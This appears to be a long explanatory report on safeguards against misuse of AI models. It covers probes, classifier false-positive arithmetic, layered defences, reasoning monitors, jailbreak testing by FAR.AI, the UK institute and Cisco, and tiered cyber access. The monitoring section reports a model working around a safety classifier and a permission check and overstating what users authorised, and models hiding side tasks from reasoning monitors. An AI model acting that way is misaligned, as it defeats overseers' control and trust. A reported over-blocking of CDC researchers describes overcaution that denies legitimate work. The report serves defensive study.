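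The finished probe did almost as well on those exchanges as a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did much better than either alone because they tended to miss different attacks, whereas two ordinary classifiers made more similar mistakes. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Someone who knows exactly how a probe works may be able to write prompts that fool it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found that several existing detectors failed against such attackers, and proposed one that tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer. It caught 95% of jailbreaks in their standard test and 85% when the attacker knew the method. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of those that merely sound dangerous,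 such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. The tests used small, old open models. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internal activity, which should make this kind of attack harder against a commercial service.

Developers can use a model's internal activity to interrupt a jailbreak as well as to detect one. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, had an open model skip the layers that showed the strongest signs of an attack. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be far too much for a popular chatbot.

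### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 50 blocked requests are harmful.

The classifier isn't bad. The trouble is that harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one, and a tiny fraction of an enormous group can easily be larger than nearly all of a tiny group. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the harmful share of blocked requests is

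*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

With the figures above, 1.9% of blocked requests are harmful. Perfect detection would barely raise this share, because it would catch only five more harmful requests. Halving the false positive rate would spare 2,500 harmless requests and raise the share to 3.7%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block no more than about one harmless request in 100,000.

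The share depends heavily on who is asking. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, as might be true of a service for finding people's addresses, about 66% of the requests the same classifier blocked would be harmful. A company therefore can't assume that a classifier will be as accurate in one product as it was in another.

Because harmful requests are so rare, a 5% false positive rate, though respectable in a research paper, would also be far too high for a filter on all traffic. A detector like Zhang and colleagues' would block about 500,000 harmless requests in this example to catch the same 95 harmful ones. It might still be useful as a first stage. A first stage that passes on 5.5% of traffic sends 550,000 requests to the second. If those include 99 of the 100 harmful requests, the harmful share rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,600, which makes the second classifier's task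 much easier.

A single block is poor evidence that a user means harm. A service that suspended everyone it blocked would mostly suspend students, nurses and programmers. Staff review would help, but reviewing the 5,095 blocks in the example at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is more proportionate than suspending the user, and repeated blocks on one account are better evidence than a single block.

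Whether 95 correct blocks justify 5,000 mistaken ones depends on the harm. They probably do if the 95 people wanted help with a biological weapon and the others could get a decent answer from an older model, but they do not if the 95 wanted an insulting poem. This is the best argument for separate classifiers, each with its own margin, instead of one filter for everything a company wants to block. No company has published a reliable count of harmful requests, partly because the count would have to include those its classifiers missed.

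### When layers fail together

A second invented example shows what a company gains by adding layers. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same requests, 10% gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. For 10,000 harmful requests, that is the difference between 10 successes and 1,000.

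Real safeguards fall somewhere between failing independently and all failing on the same requests, and even a fairly small shared weakness can greatly increase the share of harmful requests that get past all of them. For example, if 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that none of three safeguards can detect, and each safeguard separately misses about another 5%, then each misses about 10% when tested alone. Together they miss slightly more than 5%, which is about 50 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. Attackers increase this share further because they look for the shared weakness and keep using it.

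If any one of three safeguards can block a request, a harmful request has to get past all of them, but the false positive rate can rise from 0.05% for one safeguard to as much as 0.15% for three. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the second classifier checks only the requests that the probe flags. This keeps false positives low, but an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so the probe's threshold has to be low enough to catch almost every attack.

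Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how real defences combine. They took 15 published defences of three kinds: guards that screen the request, changes to the prompt that make the model more careful, and guards that screen the answer together with the request. They chose five strong attacks from an initial 19 and tested the defences against them, alone and in combination. No single defence was best at everything. Changing the prompt was the weakest approach, cutting attack success by 30.5% at most. The researchers recommend three combinations for companies with different priorities:

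| Priority | Combination | Cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Total size of the guards (parameters) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two request guards, one prompt change, three answer guards | 97.4% | 9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | Two request guards, two answer guards | 94.6% | 7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | Two request guards | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

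The pair of request guards in the "usefulness" combination left 17.7% of attack success intact when used alone, and the pair of answer guards left 16.3%. If the two pairs had failed independently, together they would have left about 2.9%. They actually left 5.4%, nearly twice as much but still far less than either pair alone. The comparison is approximate because these figures are averages over several attacks, but it suggests that screening at both stages is well worth doing and that multiplying the miss rates underestimates how much attack success remains.

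The combinations also cut attack success by 84.8% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations wrongly blocked 7.2% to 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts, while the low-memory one blocked 1.2%. Those prompts were designed to sound dangerous, so the rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% on ordinary traffic. But a company whose customers often discuss crime or medicine might prefer the low-memory combination because it wrongly blocked fewer of these prompts.

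Luo and Han tested only single prompts, not long conversations, and chose attacks that worked well against undefended models. An attacker who knew which guards a company used could probably succeed more often. The researchers also chose the best defences at each stage before combining them, so they may have missed a pair of mediocre defences that each stop attacks the other misses. They left out the leading models because built-in safeguards had reduced attack success to nearly zero in trial runs. The study is therefore most useful to a company that runs an open-weight or inexpensive model and has to add its own protection.

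### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, which a monitor, usually another language model, can also screen. It may show, for example, that the model noticed a problem but found reasons to continue. This is especially useful for agents, where the harm may lie in a series of actions that each look routine. A monitor that sees an agent copying files can't easily tell a backup from a theft, but the agent's reasoning may show what the files are for.

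The monitor depends on the model writing down what actually led to its answer. Training does not guarantee this, and a developer that penalises suspicious-looking reasoning may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report from May that draws on 25 expert interviews, examined how this and other kinds of oversight might become harder. By December, the institute considered visible reasoning less dependable because newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. In September, Anthropic had similarly found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side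 tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it also found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together, all problem behaviours of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. These cases are a reason to record what an agent does as well as what it writes, and to keep the monitor's settings where the agent can't change them. Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to stop an answer, but a company shouldn't ignore a warning from a classifier or a probe because the model's reasoning looks innocent.

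## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Testers attack the system to find out whether all of these layers would stop a determined person. They usually report an attack success rate, the number of universal jailbreaks, the hours an expert needed, or the money an attacker would have to spend. All four figures depend on choices that headlines tend to leave out.

### What each figure leaves out

Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 10 of 100 harmful requests. Its attack success rate is 10% whether it always works on the same ten requests and never on the rest, or works on any request about one time in ten. In the second case, someone who asks for the same thing 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it. Testers who try each request only once can't tell the two cases apart. Xu and colleagues add that a success rate doesn't show whether an attack also works on other models, and that two attacks with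 similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different fixes. They compared 13 attacks and five defences on several measures, and the results often contradicted what success rates alone would have suggested.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this gives a 63% chance of a break, which makes refusal training inadequate by itself for the most serious harms. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, it listed 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 95% for Gemini and 51% for GPT. Gemini is about four times as likely to break on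 a single attempt, but a persistent attacker would have a good chance against either model.

Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that has blocked a prompt will probably block it again, so plain repetition succeeds less often than the formula implies. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than it implies, at least until the provider suspends the account.

Counting universal jailbreaks better reflects what a serious attacker needs, which is a long run of useful answers. But the count depends on the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. Under FAR.AI's rule, a technique that works on 76% of requests counts and one that works on 74% doesn't, although they are about equally dangerous. The count also ignores narrow jailbreaks, so it is the wrong measure of how well safeguards protect personal data.

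The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard depends on the expert. Someone who has already broken three versions of a product will probably break the fourth faster than a newcomer, and a hundred volunteers who spend an hour each are a weaker test than one specialist who spends a hundred hours. The cost in money similarly depends on the attacker's tools, and it covers only the search for a jailbreak. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, everyone else can use it for free.

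None of the four measures counts the harmless requests that a model refuses, so testers need to send harmless requests as well as attacks. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Testers who sent only attacks would have counted that strictness as a strength.

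### Checking that an answer is useful

A grader that looks at tone will mistake a cheerful reply containing only generalities for a successful jailbreak, and will mistake a reply that apologises and warns the user about the law for a refusal, even if it then supplies everything they asked for. Xu and colleagues give the grader the original harmful request instead of the disguised version, since the disguise may have changed the wording so much that the grader can't tell what the attacker wanted.

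Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score each answer from 0 to 1 on three measures. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 for how fully it complied, at least 0.75 for addressing the attacker's actual goal, and at least 0.5 for how much of a list of expected harmful details it contained.

To check the grader, five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader agreed with them on 89%. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. These figures may slightly overstate the grader's accuracy, because the team re-examined only the answers where the grader and the first human label disagreed, so any mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed.

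The grader's misses matter because a jailbreak must reach a 75% threshold to count as universal. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that really works on 90% of requests will score about 69% on average and fall short. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%. The misses can't be that evenly spread in practice, since the same grader found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. But FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

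The grader also doesn't check whether the details are correct. FAR.AI built its lists of expected details from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so an answer could match the list and still fail in a laboratory. Timm and colleagues think this makes little difference to how the models compare, partly because strong models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the results measure how well the safeguards held, not how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

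### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published the most detailed public comparison so far of companies' safeguards. It covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half were technical requests that stated no purpose but had little legitimate use, and half were less technical but openly harmful.

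The team combined its published building blocks into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 combinations. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated weak ones in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. It then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests with the same pass mark. Theattacks that passed were tested on all 72 requests, and FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% in one or more domains.

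| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by grading errors. In August, F5, a company that sells security products, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last (*capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

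Expert guidance made attacks much more successful against the two weaker models. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Many of the 385 successes share the same building blocks, so they don't each represent a separate flaw. The success rates of random and expert-guided attacks were strongly correlated (0.93) across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains. A company could therefore use cheap random testing to find its weakest domains, but the number of failures wouldn't be a reliable estimate of what an expert could do.

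The researchers also made each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests. Grok's safeguards evidently responded more reliably to stated intent than to dangerous content. OpenAI found the same weakness in its o3 model.

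The two strongest models seem to have got their results in different ways. Anthropic's system rejected all the plain requests to Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. OpenAI's system rejected most of the requests about biology and hacking at that stage but very few about chemical weapons, so in chemistry GPT-5.6 Sol must have relied more on its own refusals or on later checks. Researchers admire Fable 5's security, while defenders complain about its wide safety margin, which blocks some harmless work. Both may be right, because FAR.AI sent only harmful requests and its ranking doesn't account for the harmless work that is blocked.

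A newer model isn't always safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where its predecessor had ten with expert guidance. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had a similar number to its predecessor or more. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks on V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Developers should keep old jailbreaks and run all of them against each release.

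FAR.AI used its results to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Failing is strong evidence of a fixable problem, because other companies already use defences that stop the same attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, because the standard covers only fixed attacks through a chat interface, and the claims of permission that worked so well for real attackers were mostly made to coding agents. FAR.AI also chose requests with few innocent uses, which makes grading easier but leaves out the dual-use questions where it is hardest to decide what to block.

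One advantage of the standard over companies' own reports is that everyone faces the same test. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so a government may care less about the average strength of safeguards than about the most weakly protected capable model that people can access. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

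### Where the $14,000 comes from

For the two weaker models, FAR.AI divided its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It couldn't do this for a model in which it found none, so it calculated a lower bound on the cost per jailbreak instead.

Imagine that a share *q* of all the possible attacks in FAR.AI's collection are universal. The chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is (1 − *q*)^1000, which is close to e^(−1000*q*). The researchers asked how large *q* could be before a complete failure became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

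e^(−1000*q*) = 0.05, so 1000*q* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and *q* ≈ 0.3%

If, by the statistical rule of three, at most 0.3% of the attacks work, an attacker who picks them at random will have to try at least about 334 on average to find one that does. FAR.AI estimates that the whole search would cost $14,200, or about $43 per attack. Most of the cost comes from repeated testing, because an attacker who wants a dependable tool has to test each attack on many requests. FAR.AI calculates that it takes 103 requests, at roughly 41 cents each, to confirm that an attack clears the 75% threshold.

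The bound is an average. If 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker still has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, at a cost of about $4,300. The bound also applies only to random search through this collection, which leaves out automated search. According to FAR.AI, automated search can be especially effective against well-defended models.

Oddly, FAR.AI also gives the same $14,200 bound for every case in which it found nothing, even though its formula uses each model's own price. The bound is the same whether an attacker tests every attack in full or tries each one on eight requests first. That shortcut lowers the estimate for Grok in chemistry from $719 to $102, so it should lower the bound as well. The true bound for an attacker who uses the shortcut may therefore be well below $14,000.

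These are the estimates for an attacker who uses the shortcut and stops after one success:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

FAR.AI's public summary gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, compared with $206 here and $954 for an attacker who skips the shortcut. The $24 figure is an average over many jailbreaks, while the other two estimate the cost of finding and confirming one, adjusted for near-duplicates. The models rank the same whichever method FAR.AI uses, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. The summary also says the $58 attack on Grok works across every domain, which seems overstated because the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology.

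### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lets its experts adapt their methods during a test, which makes its tests harder to standardise but closer to what a capable attacker would do. Davies, whose team has worked with most of the leading companies, uses "universal jailbreak" to mean a jailbreak that lets a person carry out a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model, which is a stricter standard than getting one shocking reply.

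In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier one and about seven hours for the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The safeguards may have improved by more than that, since the testers had presumably become more skilled. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a company that has invested little in safeguards could still release a model that experts can jailbreak in 10 minutes.

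Protection can also vary greatly within one model. The institute's experts took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biology, but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. FAR.AI found a similar pattern, and even Grok and Gemini resisted attacks much better in biology than elsewhere. Companies have put more work into the risks that worry them most. That work seems to matter more than a model's capability, which was only weakly correlated with resistance in the institute's comparison.

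A buyer should ask for test results on the harm that matters to them, because a strong score on safeguards against biological weapons is almost no evidence that a model will protect a stranger's phone number.

The institute found a weakness in every system it tested. In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, but when FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks against the same model at the end of June, none was universal. OpenAI may have repaired the weakness by then. Even if it hadn't, both results could be right, because the institute's experts could adapt their approach after each refusal, while FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same. Defences generally do worse when testers adapt to them. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's successor or Fable 5 therefore doesn't show that none exists.

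An attack that took the government institute's experts six hours might take a criminal longer, because the experts have years of practice and companies sometimes give official testers information or access that outsiders lack. Expert hours are most useful for comparing systems that the same team tested under the same conditions.

### Why Cisco and FAR.AI seem to disagree

In the same month that FAR.AI found two models with no universal jailbreaks, news outlets reported that Cisco had found no model fully resistant to questions about biological weapons. Constantin writes that Cisco's researchers got such information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Both findings can be true, because a model with no universal jailbreak may still answer some harmful questions.

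Cisco looked for any failure, whereas FAR.AI looked for one technique that worked on three quarters of the requests in a domain. A model that answered half of FAR.AI's biology requests could have no universal jailbreak by that standard, but it would not be "fully resistant". FAR.AI's measure is more relevant to someone planning a long project, while Cisco's better indicates whether a patient user can occasionally get an answer that the company meant to block.

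Another difference is that Cisco's researchers steered each exchange gradually over several turns, while FAR.AI put the attack in a single message and sometimes sent one fixed follow-up regardless of the reply. In Cisco's earlier tests, attacks over several turns succeeded more often than single prompts, so it isn't surprising that its method was more successful here.

Differences in grading could explain much of the remaining gap between Cisco's results and FAR.AI's. "Information about biological weapons" can range from the history of anthrax to a laboratory protocol, and FAR.AI counted an answer only if it was specific enough to use. The product names also don't identify which models Cisco tested, because "ChatGPT" and "Claude" each cover several models of different strengths. A result for a smaller or older Claude model wouldn't contradict FAR.AI's result for Fable 5.

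The headline's 88% success rate may come from a broader Cisco test instead of the biological questions. In May, Cisco reported a rate of 88.3% for the weakest of 15 closed models in longer conversations. Whichever test it comes from, 88% is the worst result and not a typical one.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers believe that a model's own safeguards aren't enough. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it wants developers and governments to adopt its standard, and a wide gap between models makes the standard look more necessary. Neither interest is a reason to dismiss the results, but FAR.AI's claims are easier to check because it has published far more about its method.

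Both tests involve requesting harmful text from a model and grading the reply. Tests of single requests miss harm that someone spreads over a whole workflow, according to CybersecAsia's report on coding-assistant research led by Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

### Whether complete protection is possible

AISI found a weakness in every system it tested. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), thinks a system without one is mathematically impossible. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to AI safeguards. NIST publicised the proof in June, along with Vassilev's conclusion that some prompt will always get past any fixed collection of safeguards.

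Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin about the length of computer programs. Chaitin's version starts with a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The statement to check is "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". This is true of infinitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter and each outputs at most one prompt.

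Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof, and prints the first prompt the checker confirms. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits (20 bits for a million), so when *n* is large, the program is much shorter than *n* bits. It would then print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore cannot confirm the statement for any prompt, no matter how many prompts it is true of.

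This is a sound way to show that some truths about program length have no proof. Vassilev then concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but this doesn't seem to follow. A filter can block a request for a bomb without determining the length of the shortest program that prints the request. In the proof, *x* even comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks.

The conclusion also can't be true of every finite set of safeguards. A very short filter could block every prompt, or every prompt except ten approved questions about the weather, and no jailbreak would get past it. A valid version of the theorem would have to require that the system remain useful, and Vassilev's proof doesn't use that condition.

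Real models also accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev covers this case with a second version of the proof, which relies on the same statement about program length. He also points out, correctly, that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern model, though this is a practical limit rather than a logical one.

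In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no rulebook based on checkable evidence can approve every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one. The paper considers a gatekeeper that reads code written by an AI assistant and decides whether to run it. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists, is true. Running it for a million steps wouldn't show whether the next step would be harmful.

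Under the theorem, the gatekeeper still has a good option: approving only programs it can verify. It will reject some safe programs, but it never has to run an unsafe one. Setting a time limit makes every program checkable, although checking some programs takes about as long as running them to the limit. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause trouble, not from typical ones. The theorem doesn't apply directly to prompts, but companies face the same choice when they set a classifier's safety margin.

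Vassilev's proof has a gap, but its conclusion is probably right for any model that is useful for dual-use work. A filter that sees only the words cannot allow a security tester and block a thief who types the same ones. Users can also rephrase a request in endless ways, as Vassilev argues. The institute's record of succeeding every time is better evidence for the conclusion than the theorem is.

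Safeguards are still useful despite these limits, and Vassilev doesn't claim otherwise. The proof doesn't provide a way to find a working prompt. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates, and planning how to limit the damage and recover when a jailbreak succeeds. The aim is to make new jailbreaks require more resources to find than attackers have.

The cost needed to deter an attack depends on the attacker. If FAR.AI's estimate is right, a cost of $14,000 would stop a bored teenager and probably most people acting alone in anger. It would hardly deter the extortionist Anthropic caught in 2025, whose ransom demands started at $75,000. A company can make a jailbreak less worthwhile by fixing it quickly, because an attacker who expects it to last a week has only that long to recover the cost.

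## Deciding who gets access and watching for misuse

Quick repairs make jailbreaks less valuable, but they don't help when a criminal sends exactly the kind of request the company wants to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone might type either to fix the flaws or to exploit them. A better classifier can't tell these uses apart, because the text is the same.

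### What identity adds to the text

The text of the request doesn't show who sent it, or whether the system's owner has agreed to the work. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people send that request, 10 of them are thieves, and an identity check approves 90% of the honest people and 5% of the thieves. On average, 891 honest people and 0.5 thieves get through, so the share of thieves falls from one in 100 among the senders to about one in 1,800 among those approved. The check also turns away 99 honest people. No filter could get the same result from the request alone.

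Authorisation is harder to verify than identity. A passport can confirm a tester's identity, but not that a hospital has hired them to attack its network. Anthropic asks companies' own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI tells users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. For individual jobs, both companies seem to rely largely on the customer's word. The identity check still helps because the AI company knows whom to ban or sue. OpenAI's contract requires most approved customers to cover the cost of third-party claims if someone misuses their credentials.

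### The tiers in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and makers of critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. It argued that abilities like the model's would soon spread, so defenders had to act first (statement quoted by Fortune, 2026). By June about 200 groups had access (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these groups could affect more than 100 million people (Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*).

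That June, Anthropic turned one underlying model into two products. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that send risky requests to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. In October, Anthropic opened newer versions of Mythos to a much wider group through three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI started its own scheme in February and reorganised it in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

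| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Photo ID or business verification, multi-factor login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Evidence of testing experience, background checks, company-controlled devices |
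| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | As above, plus a review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Identity check, and a hardware security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Approval of the organisation, with separate approval for the newest cyber model |

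Approval does not remove every limit. Anthropic forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in all three tiers, and its biology safeguards stay on.

Switching off a classifier also leaves a model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which OpenAI designed for more routine work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained separately and offers only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

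The result also shows how valuable a stolen Red account would be. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software's access keys for the model at least every seven days. OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a physical key, which a thief can't copy over the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

Access rules get stricter as models improve. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and that the company reserved Astra's most advanced functions for a small group of testers. In late November, OpenAI was offering reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only under Red.

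### Who gets left out

Anthropic's October change partly addresses Moussouris's complaint that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos. Independent researchers and maintainers of free software projects can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Independent penetration testers still can't apply on their own, because neither company takes applications from individuals for the tiers that cover this work. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply to Anthropic, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for clients. A talented newcomer working alone can't meet those conditions. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its co-founder Clement Delangue argued that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need powerful unrestricted models (Soni and Singh).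 Hugging Face has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it hosts open models, but it had also just experienced the problem.

Mistakes about who gets access are hard to challenge. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its own verification process, then made them reapply with no guarantee of success. Its support staff can't overturn a failed check or explain why it failed. Secrecy makes the check harder to cheat, but OpenAI could let a second person review a refusal without revealing how the check works. That would also fit OpenAI's promise in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) to avoid arbitrary access decisions.

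Users outside the United States depend for access on a government they can't vote for. The June export order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the US. When the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return, Anthropic restored it first to a set of American organisations, while its foreign partners waited. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to the leading models as increasingly a matter of national security, and Washington's politics as volatile. A European electricity company that relies on Mythos to find flaws could lose it overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Such a company would be sensible to keep a capable open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face advised.

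### Watching accounts over time

Identity checks happen before the work starts, so they can't detect when an honest customer later turns dishonest or loses a password. Companies therefore also review past traffic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping that one gets through. The repetition is obvious across the series, even though each message may look like an ordinary failure. Extortion and espionage campaigns may also become visible only when software analyses many requests together.

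Usually, an automated system flags possible misuse, then a staff member reads the relevant conversations and decides whether to ban the account. A ban is easy to evade if a new account needs only a new email address. Bans should work better in the verified tiers, since most people have only one legal identity. This is a good reason to require an identity check for access to the most dangerous abilities.

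One company's records may also contain only part of an operation. The person who broke into the Mexican agencies used both Claude and GPT-4.1, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have followed the whole attack from its own logs. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports with officials before publication. Rival developers also need this information to ban the same people.

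Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows that monitoring can catch serious operations, though sometimes too late. In one case it describes, criminals stole login tokens in about 34 hours, so a weekly review of the logs would have been far too slow.

The report can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because it leaves out the cases the company missed. A rise in reported cases could mean more crime or better detection. Outsiders could roughly estimate this share by taking attackers found some other way, such as those whose logs Cisco Talos discovered online, and asking the provider how many it had already banned. The rate for all attackers would probably be lower than for this group, since more careful attackers are harder to catch. Companies should also publish how many bans they reverse on appeal, because a detection rate doesn't measure how many innocent people lose their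 accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself (DW). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

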